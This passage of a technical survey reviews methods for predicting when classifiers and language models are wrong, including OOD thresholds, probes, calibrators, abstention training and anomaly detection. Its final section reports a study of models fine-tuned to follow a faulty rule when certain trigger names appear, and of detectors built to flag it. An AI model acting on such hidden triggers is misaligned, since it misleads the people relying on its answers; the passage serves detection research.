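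The second measure, DS-AURC, adapts the area under the risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of familiar inputs accepted. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the lowest selective risk at each coverage level and averages these risks over all levels.

The next table compares softmax probability alone with the best result from adding any of the OOD scores tested. Near-OOD images resemble the training data, and far-OOD images do not.

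| Test | F1, confidence alone | Best DS-F1 | AURC, confidence alone | Best DS-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.098 | 0.077 |

Adding a second score reduced AURC by 15% to 21% on far-OOD images but only 3% to 6% on near-OOD ones. F1 improved only slightly in every case, and most on CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images.

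The same experiments retested SIRC and the plug-in rule as single scores. On CIFAR-100, SIRC had a slightly better AURC than the softmax probability. On ImageNet, with a transformer classifier, every version of both methods was worse than the softmax probability for near- and far-OOD images alike.

### What the best pair of thresholds implies in use

The best pair of thresholds can never score worse than one threshold on the same test data, because setting the second threshold low enough to pass every input reproduces the single-score system. This would be true even if the second score were random noise. With enough pairs to try, noise would often appear to help a little by removing a few errors from that test set by chance. A higher DS-F1 is therefore not enough to show that a second score is useful.

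A deployed system has to fix its thresholds before it sees the inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* tests this setting in one experiment, with softmax probability as the confidence score and ReAct as the OOD score. The researchers chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 photographs mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested them on CIFAR-100 mixed with handwritten digits.

| System | F1, thresholds chosen beforehand | F1, thresholds chosen on the test data |
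|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 0.244 | 0.272 |
| OOD score only | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Both | 0.260 | 0.319 |

With thresholds chosen beforehand, using both scores was still best, but only by 0.011. The pair did 0.059 worse than with thresholds fitted to the test data, and worse than the OOD score alone with a well-chosen threshold. The best confidence threshold was 0.927 on the validation data but 0.371 on the test data. In this experiment, choosing the right thresholds mattered more than adding a second score.

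If the shop wants to use two thresholds, it should choose them on one set of past replies and test them on a later set. It should choose the thresholds for the single-score systems the same way, so that the comparison is fair. Both sets also need OOD questions, ideally of different kinds.

### Combinations tested on language models

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combined two scores that both aim to predict wrong answers, without an OOD score. This fits the case in which only correctness matters. The rules designed for OOD inputs come from research on images:

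| Combination | Models in the tests |
|---|---|
| Rank-sum of perplexity and distance (Ren and colleagues) | Summarization and translation models |
| Regression on token distances and answer probability (Vazhentsev and colleagues) | Language models |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement (Del and colleagues) | Reasoning models |
| Several scores used as separate statistical tests (*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*) | Language models |
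| Logistic regression on entropy and a correctness probe (Phillips and colleagues) | Language models |
| Weighted sum of error probability and density ratio (Narasimhan and colleagues; Franc and colleagues) | Image classifiers |
| SIRC (Xia and Bouganis) | Image classifiers |
| Two thresholds (*From Misclassifications to Outliers*) | Image classifiers |

Phillips and colleagues started from the weakness of semantic entropy that the ten "Sydney" answers illustrate. When Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions, many of its answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. They call these wrong answers "confidently wrong".

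To separate them, they trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probe reads the hidden state of the last token before the answer begins. It gave the zero-entropy questions a wide range of scores, with higher risk for many of those that the model got wrong. A logistic regression then combined the two scores:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁ · entropy + w₂ · (1 − p_correct))))

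Here p_correct is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is right, and the regression fits the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ to answers already marked right or wrong.

The experiments covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions turned into open-ended ones. Each dataset had 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing. Semantic entropy was calculated from ten sampled answers per question. The table gives AUROC with failures as the positive class, in the order semantic entropy / probe / both.

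| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 / 0.813 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.642 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 / 0.888 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.709 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.671 / 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 / 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.746 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.755 / 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 / 0.750 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.759 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.569 / 0.628 |

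Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally improves on entropy alone, but the evidence for semantic entropy is weaker than this suggests. Combining the probe with semantic entropy gave a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in only five of the twelve tests, three of them with Qwen. The combination did better in seven tests on excess AURC, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking. With 150 test questions, many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

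The case for the probe is stronger when the entropy score takes little compute. Adding the probe to the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens raised AUROC in ten of twelve tests. Most of that gain came from the probe, since the combination's AUROC was never more than 0.015 above that of the probe alone. This combination needs no extra samples, while the one with semantic entropy needs ten.

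The researchers also checked whether the systems kept to a chosen error rate. For targets between 5% and 30%, they set a threshold on the 150 calibration questions, then measured the average gap between the target and the actual error rate on the test questions. Adding the probe to semantic entropy narrowed the gap in five of the twelve tests. With Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap fell from 21.5 to 5.7 percentage points, but with Qwen on BioASQ it grew from 19.7 to 38.9.

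Phillips and colleagues trained the regression and the probe on the same 700 questions, which may explain why the combination often did worse than semantic entropy. A probe's predictions are usually more accurate on the questions it was trained on, so the regression may have given the probe too much weight. The regression was still able to use the information in semantic entropy, since the combination beat the probe alone in all twelve tests. Phillips and colleagues expect the bias from sharing training questions to be mild. With Ministral on MedicalQA, however, adding a weak probe cut AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. Training the regression on the probe's predictions for held-out questions would make the probe's weight better reflect its accuracy on new questions.

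## Predictors trained on recorded right and wrong answers

The probe that Phillips and colleagues added to semantic entropy had learned from questions the model had already answered. Anyone who can mark a model's answers can build such a predictor:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers, and save whatever the predictor will read, such as token probabilities or hidden states.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
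3. Train a second model to predict the marks from the saved information.
4. Choose a threshold on other marked answers that the second model has not seen.

The second model is often a logistic regression, like the one that combined the probe with semantic entropy. Training sets its weights to the values that make the recorded marks most likely.

Because the predictor is trained on whether the model's answers were right or wrong, it can give a familiar question a low score if the model tends to get that kind of question wrong. However, someone has to mark the answers, and the marks describe one version of one model. If the shop replaces its assistant with a newer model, the old marks no longer show which questions the assistant gets wrong.

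### Learning a classifier's confidence

Corbière, Thome and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). They started from the observation that the largest softmax probability can be high for a wrong class. The probability of the true class is a better guide to whether the prediction is correct. Suppose a classifier is given two photographs of cats. It gives the first 0.60 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.10 for fox, and the second 0.50 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.05 for fox. Ranking by the largest probability puts the wrong first prediction above the correct second one, while ranking by the probability of "cat" puts the correct prediction on top.

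With K classes, a classifier is always right if it assigns the true class a probability above 1/2, and always wrong if that probability is below 1/K. The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so a small second network, ConfidNet, is trained to estimate the probability assigned to the true class from the classifier's features.

A classifier usually makes few errors on its own training images, so ConfidNet has few failures to learn from. This may be one reason the plain softmax score did better overall in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison than networks with extra confidence training. Failures are easier to collect for language models, since a team can ask them new questions.

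### Adding one unfamiliar domain

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a trained predictor on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answered by selecting words from a passage. They also used five other datasets, with passages from news articles, web snippets and other sources.

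Each experiment used one of the five as a known unfamiliar domain, which the predictor could learn from, and another as an unknown one, which appeared only in the test. The predictor, called a calibrator, was a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. It was trained on 1,600 marked SQuAD answers and 1,600 from the known domain. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from the unknown domain. The table gives averages over all 20 pairings.

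| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax probability, with BERT also trained on the known domain | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row is calculated from BERT's accuracy on the mixture, which was 60% (81% on SQuAD and an average of 39% on the other datasets). With a perfect ranking, BERT would first answer the 60% of questions it gets right, then add ones it gets wrong until accuracy fell to 80%, at a coverage of 0.60/0.80, or 75%. The calibrator closed less than a third of the gap between softmax's coverage and this limit.

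Softmax did badly because it was overconfident only on the unfamiliar questions. At a softmax probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the unfamiliar questions, but a single threshold treats both cases the same. If all the questions came from one source, overconfidence would not change their ranking by confidence. The calibrator had almost no advantage when Kamath and colleagues tested SQuAD alone or an unfamiliar domain alone.

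Passage length varies between datasets, so it may have helped the calibrator recognise an unfamiliar source. Without passage length as a feature, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. The calibrator may therefore have worked partly as an OOD detector, but it learned from answers marked right or wrong how much to lower its confidence.

Abstaining on every OOD question would have been too cautious. With a perfect OOD detector, the system would have answered every SQuAD question and no others, giving 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. This is slightly better than softmax but worse than either calibrator, because it discards the 39% of OOD questions that BERT got right. Abstaining would have lost fewer correct answers on SearchQA, where BERT was right 18% of the time, than on TriviaQA, where it was right 48% of the time.

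The results also depended on the choice of known domain. Using TriviaQA as the known domain helped the calibrator on SearchQA, and vice versa; both datasets use web snippets. No dataset helped much on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A team that already has examples from the domain it will face may do better to train the answering model on them. Training BERT on examples from the new domain gave an AURC of 16.4%, compared with 17.9% for training the calibrator on them.

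### Outlier exposure

There is another way to use unfamiliar examples. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained classifiers on ordinary images together with deliberately foreign ones. The training objective adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · [−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x_out)]

The second term is smallest when the network gives a foreign image x_out the same probability for all K classes. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence on the foreign images, and often on other kinds of foreign image too, so low confidence becomes a better sign that an input is OOD.

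Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenMix* that outlier exposure did not improve detection of a classifier's ordinary errors. This is probably because unrelated images, such as photographs of gravel, contain little information about which cats look like dogs, so a network trained to be unsure about them can still confidently call a cat a dog.

Their own method, OpenMix, blends each foreign image with an ordinary one and adds a "reject" class. A blend of 70% cat and 30% foreign image gets the label 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "reject". The network thus also learns from images between ordinary and foreign, where its confidence should fall gradually. OpenMix improved detection of both misclassified and OOD images.

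Outlier exposure gives every unfamiliar example the same target, whether or not the model could have handled it. Kamath and colleagues point out that their setting instead rewards a model for answering unfamiliar questions correctly. If the shop used Catalan questions as the outliers in outlier exposure, its assistant would learn to assign low confidence to all its Catalan answers. A calibrator trained on Catalan answers marked right or wrong could learn which ones to release.

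### Probes on hidden states

Kamath and colleagues' calibrator took only seven numbers as input. A probe takes a hidden state of several thousand numbers, which may contain information about correctness that is missing from the output probabilities.

A probe's performance depends on which token it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compared probes at different positions in the question and the answer. For one of the models tested, moving the probe from the end of the question to the last token of the exact answer raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.83 on trivia and from 0.72 to 0.95 on mathematics. The last token of the exact answer, such as "14" or "days", can be anywhere in a longer reply, so a program has to find it before the probe can read it.

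A question-only probe does not get this gain, but it can run before the model writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained one to predict whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests. On 444 tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the probe's average AUROC was 0.881. The study also tested prompt length alone, since longer task descriptions may go with harder tasks, and this gave 0.657. The researchers removed the part of each hidden-state coordinate that could be predicted linearly from prompt length. They also kept only one attempt per task, because a probe trained on one attempt and tested on another could simply recognise the task.

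Choosing the layer and token can make a probe look better than it is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) picked the best layer and token for each mathematics dataset using validation questions, then ran the probe on a separate test set. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the score fell from 0.891 in validation to 0.846 in testing on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and from 0.867 to 0.679 on AIME problems, though the AIME test set had only 30 problems.

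Probes also help more on some tasks than on others. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained them on averaged hidden states from six models. They measured how useful a score is for deciding which outputs to trust, averaged over all thresholds, with a maximum of 1. If half of the outputs are right, giving every output the same average probability earns 0.75. When models called software tools, the best probes scored 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the recalibrated output probability. The figures were 0.83 and 0.79 on multiple-choice exams, and 0.78 and 0.77 on summaries of scientific papers. The method is therefore worth the effort of marking outputs as right or wrong for tool calls, but hardly for summaries.

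### Whether probes work on new tasks

A probe trained on trivia would work on any task if hidden states had one direction that meant "this answer is right" for every task. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *No Answer Needed*. Their question-only probes, trained on generic trivia for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

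Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). The linear classifiers they trained on different tasks had little in common and failed to transfer. When they forced each classifier to use only a few coordinates of the hidden state, the sets of coordinates for different tasks barely overlapped. Mixing classifiers and tasks didn't solve the problem. They suggest that the classifiers fail to transfer because the hidden states for each task form a separate cluster.

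*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) measured the cosine between correctness directions for science questions, biology exams and TruthfulQA, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In five models, no pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17. If each direction runs from the average state of wrong answers to the average state of right ones, then at a cosine of 0.17 a probe from one task captures only 17% of the other task's gap between right and wrong answers. A small cosine doesn't rule out transfer, though, because the probe could still be useful if the states vary little along its direction.

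The disagreement may be largely because the positive result tested transfer between datasets that all cover factual knowledge, while the negative results tested transfer between different tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues' distance method, which also learns from answers marked right or wrong, likewise lost most of its accuracy on TruthfulQA when they fitted it on other datasets.

Fine-tuning a whole model to check answers can transfer better than untrained self-verification. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each, then trained a copy of it to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. With right answers as the positives, the trained copy reached an AUROC of 0.852 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.779 for P(True), the untrained method. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions not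 used in training, it reached 0.787, compared with 0.648. Fitting a logistic regression to the original P(True) score with the same 8,000 marked answers brought no gain, so the improvement came from what the copy had learned about questions and answers.

### Recognising hard problems or wrong answers

A probe can appear to transfer because it detects which problems are hard. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems and gets nine right on the first and one right on the second. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first problem the same high score and every attempt at the second the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but it doesn't separate right attempts from wrong ones within either problem.

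Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found this pattern in code. They trained predictors on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm puzzles, and tested them on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. They also did the reverse. Predictions of whether a program was correct transferred fairly well, but largely because the predictors identified problems on which the model tended to fail. The predictors were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem. Such a predictor could be useful for deciding which problems to send to a stronger model, but it would be poor at choosing the best of ten programs for one problem.

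The researchers also asked each model whether a program was correct and tried to predict when its verdict was right. No method did this reliably when the benchmark changed. For a change of programming language, they tried a probe that reads only part of the hidden state. To find that part, they ran the model on two programs, copied a small set of directions from one run's hidden state into the other's, and let the second run continue:

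h_new = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

Here h_s is the state being copied from, h_b is the state being changed, and the columns of R are the directions. Training adjusts R until the second run produces the first run's verdict. These directions therefore influence the verdict, whereas an ordinary probe may rely on features that only correlate with right answers in its training data.

With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the new probe's AUROC exceeded that of the verdict's probability by 0.11 on the training language and 0.09 on other languages. The probe beat the best of the other methods by 0.04 on average. With gpt-oss-20b, no method was clearly better than the others, so the probe's advantage may be specific to Qwen3-Coder-30B.

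### Predictors for content moderation

A team that buys access to a model usually can't read its hidden states, but it can train a predictor on the model's output. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trains such a predictor for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post breaks a rule and a person reviews doubtful cases.

The model answers with one of four numbers, which stand for no, yes, not enough evidence, and a rule too unclear to apply. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalises large weights, then predicts whether the answer is right. Its features are the probabilities of the possible answers, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model chose one of the two inconclusive answers. An inconclusive answer can also help decide what to do with a case, since a case without enough evidence may need a senior reviewer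 and an unclear rule may need rewriting.

On a set of 1,680 English texts, the regression had a higher AUROC than any single score for all seven models tested. The gain was large for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.836 to 0.935, and negligible for GPT-4o, from 0.905 to 0.906. On 1,500 videos in 12 languages, it raised AUROC for GPT-4o-mini from 0.840 to 0.887 but lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.752 to 0.683. The researchers seem to have trained a separate regression for each dataset. If so, the results don't show how a regression trained on texts would do on videos, although the researchers discuss them as generalisation between datasets.

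Bachar and colleagues also report large savings. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, their cost measure was $38 with the regression, compared with $132 for the best single score and $127 for trusting every decision. But the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the count of missed errors and also subtracts the cost of a missed error.

The test set had 135 errors, and a review cost 0.64 times as much as a missed error. The regression sent 148 cases to reviewers. The reported cost implies that about 95 of them were errors, so about 40 errors were missed. Counting each missed error as 1, these figures give a total cost of 40 + 148 × 0.64, or about 135, the same as trusting every decision. The best single score would cost about 240 because it sent 331 cases to reviewers. The regression was therefore much better at choosing cases, but reviews were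 too expensive for it to save money. At that price, a review saves money only if the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong.

### Training a model to assess itself

Yang and colleagues trained the answering model itself, rather than a second model, to decide before attempting a problem whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward of 1 if its decision matches the label from its earlier attempts at the problem and −1 if it doesn't.

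This training can change which problems the model can solve, so old labels may no longer be correct. Models fine-tuned to write only the label kept an average of 34% of their original performance in mathematics, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all of it. The researchers therefore had every trained model attempt the test problems again and judged its decisions by the new results.

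A probe leaves the answering model unchanged, but it was less accurate than reinforcement learning. On mathematics, probes that read the question had macro F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.71 for two sizes of Qwen3, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

Much of that score may come from telling easy datasets from hard ones, because the mathematics test combined school problems with AIME competition problems. When Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same dataset, macro F1 fell by only 3 to 10 percentage points. The models had therefore learned something about individual problems, but a rule based on the dataset alone would have achieved most of the score.

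Results on new subjects were mixed. Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 on mathematics after training on science, close to the 0.80 it reached when trained on mathematics. After training on mathematics, it scored only 0.51 on science, compared with 0.64 when trained on science. On 722 programming problems, models trained on mathematics or science scored between 0.57 and 0.64. Delegating at random at the same rate would have scored a little under 0.5.

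The decisions to delegate also depended on the model's own abilities. On the programming problems, Yang and colleagues compared these decisions with a rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing those that another small model, OLMoE, failed most often. The trained models scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the rule, even though the rule used 32 OLMoE attempts per problem.

Delegating only some problems to a stronger model can improve accuracy. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of math problems correctly, and a model with 235 billion parameters answered 86% correctly. Accuracy was 80% when Qwen3-4B chose which problems to delegate, compared with 72% when the same number were delegated at random.

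### Training to abstain or thresholding afterwards

A model can also learn to abstain during training. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples that mark questions beyond its knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* introduced SelectLLM, which builds selective prediction into fine-tuning so that the model improves on the questions it answers. The paper reports that SelectLLM balances coverage and performance better than standard baselines on trivia, everyday knowledge and medical concepts.

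*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the reward, so the model learns to rank its right answers above its wrong ones, and the threshold is chosen later. This gave better trade-offs between risk and coverage than rewarding accuracy or calibration. But because AURC averages over all thresholds, coverage at a strict error limit can still be very low.

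Most studies compare systems that answer different numbers of questions, which makes it hard to tell whether abstention training beats a simple threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two at matched coverage in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. If a trained model answered 73% of questions, they set the other system's threshold so that it also answered 73%, then compared error rates.

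They also separated two ways of lowering the error rate. If a share r₀ of the original answers is wrong and the system answers a share c of the questions, then

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects a net five answers, 11 errors remain, or 16%.

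TruthRL's advantage over thresholding came from the answers it corrected. On average, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong. The share was 84.6% for questions withheld by a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for a threshold on its average log-probability.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the same models only to answer correctly and applied a threshold to the results afterwards. The table gives average error rates for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Each row gives error rates at the coverage of the abstention method named in it. Both thresholds use a probe. UCPO is a newer reinforcement-learning method for abstention.

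| Abstention method | Its own error rate | Threshold on the original model | Accuracy training, then a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, average of three versions | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The lead over TruthRL is small and comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the error rate was 5.1 percentage points lower. On the other two models, the error rate was 0.3 points higher on average. The stronger argument for a threshold is that the team can adjust it. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining shifted coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

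Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence less informative, especially with Llama-3.1-8B. By fitting a new probe after the training, Zhang and colleagues kept most of the earlier probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A team that trains its model further should also fit a new probe afterward.

Terven and colleagues also compared the two approaches, using a score that penalises errors more heavily when the user asks for more confidence. None of their changes to reinforcement learning helped consistently. Compared with a calibrated threshold on P(True), the separately trained answer checker raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%.

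On NQ-Open, the checker still ranked answers well but scored worse than abstaining on every question. The threshold was set to release only answers with an estimated chance of at least 65% of being right, but about 54% of those released were right. Strict marking caused some of the shortfall. A review of a sample found correct answers that the program had marked wrong, but correcting those marks didn't bring the score above zero. The researchers had used TriviaQA answers to convert the checker's scores to probabilities, and the conversion gave probabilities that were too high for the new questions. Someone moving a trained predictor to a new domain should therefore mark some answers there before choosing a threshold, even if the ranking still looks good.

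## Anomaly detection without labelled failures

Trained predictors need recorded failures, and a team may have few or none. Suppose the shop starts letting its assistant issue refunds. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong, an employee has to check about 100,000 refunds to find 100 failures to train on. Some failures are too costly to wait for, such as a wrong refund of thousands of dollars. Others are unforeseen, and a predictor trained on refunds of the wrong amount may miss a refund sent to the wrong customer.

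Anomaly detection mainly needs examples of normal operation, which are much easier to collect than labelled failures, and it can flag kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Three ways to describe normal data

In one common version of one-class learning, the boundary around the normal examples is a sphere with centre c and radius R, and training looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of them. The program flags a case x if

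‖φ(x) − c‖² > R²

where φ(x) is the vector of features that describes x. The Mahalanobis distance works in a similar way, with an ellipsoid instead of a sphere.

Reconstruction methods learn to compress and rebuild normal examples. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input x into a few numbers and then produces a copy x̂ from them. These numbers are too few to record every detail, so the network learns the regularities of normal data. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².

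The two methods can flag different cases. Suppose each refund has two features, the price paid and the amount refunded. Normal refunds return the full price, which is between $10 and $100, so an autoencoder could store each one as a single number. Given a $90 refund on a $30 purchase, it might return the closest normal case, $60 and $60, with a squared error of 30² + 30² = 1,800. A plain sphere around the normal refunds would miss this case, which lies 43 units from the centre, within the radius of 64. But the sphere would flag a $5,000 refund on a $5,000 purchase, which the autoencoder could rebuild perfectly if it had learned only that the two amounts are equal.

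Isolation forests separate cases with random cuts. The program picks a feature, cuts its range at a random point, and repeats this within each part until every case is alone. If 99 refunds are between $10 and $100 and one is $5,000, the first cut on the refund amount isolates the large refund 98% of the time. The score is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

where h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x over many random trees, and c(n) is the average expected for n cases. With 256 cases, c(n) is about 10.2, so a case isolated after three cuts scores 0.82 and one that takes twelve scores 0.44. A new case goes through the cuts already made on the reference data.

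*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compared these methods with a more specialised detector on the plans of language-model agents, and they did poorly. The test had 1,000 sound plans and 836 into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps, such as searching for new apps during a task about a phone contract. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty plans that were flagged.

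| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Flagging every plan would have given an F1 of about 0.63, higher than either of the first two detectors scored. Advani attributes their low scores to the input, an average of the steps' text embeddings, which one wrong step among many barely changed. Trajectory Guard is an autoencoder that processes the steps in order and also learns which plans go with which tasks.

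The detector's lead is partly due to its threshold, which Advani chose using other plans with errors written by GPT-5. A team without examples of failures would not have this help. The detector caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections of real failures, but neither collection included sound runs, so we can't use them to measure how often it raises false alarms.

### Learning from unmarked answers

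The shop also has thousands of old replies that nobody has marked. Most are right and some are wrong. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, describe such a collection as a mixture:

P_unlabelled = (1 − π) · P_true + π · P_false

Here π is the unknown share of false answers. HaloScope first guesses which answers are false, then trains a classifier on its guesses:

1. **Record hidden states.** The program takes the hidden state of the last token of each answer and subtracts the average over all answers.
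2. **Find the main directions.** A singular value decomposition finds the k directions v₁, …, v_k along which these centred states vary most.
3. **Score each answer.** An answer with centred state f gets the score ζ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ · (f · vⱼ)², where σⱼ is larger for directions with more variation.
4. **Train a classifier.** Answers above a threshold count as false and the rest as true. A small neural network learns to tell the two groups apart.

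The scoring step assumes that false answers are a minority and lie farther from the average. Suppose that true answers share one hidden state and false answers share another, 10 units away. If 10% are false, the average is 1 unit from the true answers and 9 from the false ones, so their squared distances are 1 and 81. If half are false, both squared distances are 25 and the score can't separate them. If 90% are false, the true answers get the high scores and the classifier is trained on reversed labels. The main directions might also reflect something other than truth, such as the subject of the question.

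On LLaMA-2-7B, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA, with correct answers as the positive class. The best competing method reached 0.680, and a classifier trained on true labels reached 0.810. HaloScope's lead was larger on TyDi QA, a reading-comprehension dataset (0.940 versus 0.804), but less than 0.02 on trivia and conversational questions. HaloScope's classifier did better than the score ζ alone on all four datasets.

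HaloScope needed labelled answers to 100 validation questions, which Du and colleagues used to choose the layer, k and the threshold. After they set aside the test and validation questions, TruthfulQA had only about 500 questions left for unlabelled data. A natural baseline would be a probe trained on the 100 labelled answers.

Du and colleagues also scored TruthfulQA answers using the main directions from trivia answers, which lowered the AUROC only to 0.763. But the classifier was trained on TruthfulQA answers, so this result doesn't show how well a finished detector would work on a new kind of question. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which includes a chapter on HaloScope, leaves that problem to future work.

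OOD detection has a similar problem when the available data are contaminated. But the method that Narasimhan and colleagues, and Franc and colleagues, proposed for unlabelled live inputs can compare the mixture with the training set, which is a clean sample of familiar inputs. HaloScope has only the mixture, so it relies on an assumption about where false answers lie. If the shop's employees have approved some replies, the shop could use those as a clean sample instead.

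### Checking how the model reached its answer

A language model can produce a normal-looking answer through an unusual process. For example, a model that handles a shop's refunds might usually approve them because the receipt is valid, but sometimes because the customer's message contains a phrase that happened to appear with approvals in training. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch the second case without anyone having to know about the phrase. It models the network's internal activity on trusted cases, then flags outputs whose internal activity differs from that pattern.

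Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another set, such as "Bob". The detectors were trained on easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested on telling Alice-type from Bob-type prompts when the questions were hard and the names were new. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the AUROC of the best detector, with Bob-type prompts as the positives.

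| Task | Mistral: average / best | Llama: average / best |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 / 1.000 | 0.932 / 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 / 1.000 | 0.921 / 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 / 0.987 | 0.494 / 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 / 0.760 | 0.528 / 0.741 |

The best figures are optimistic, because a team without known anomalies could not tell which detector to choose. Even so, no detector came close to working on city populations with Llama, although the model had learned to treat the two types of name differently. Detectors also scored poorly with Llama on language inference, science questions and hemispheres, but there the model had not learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect.

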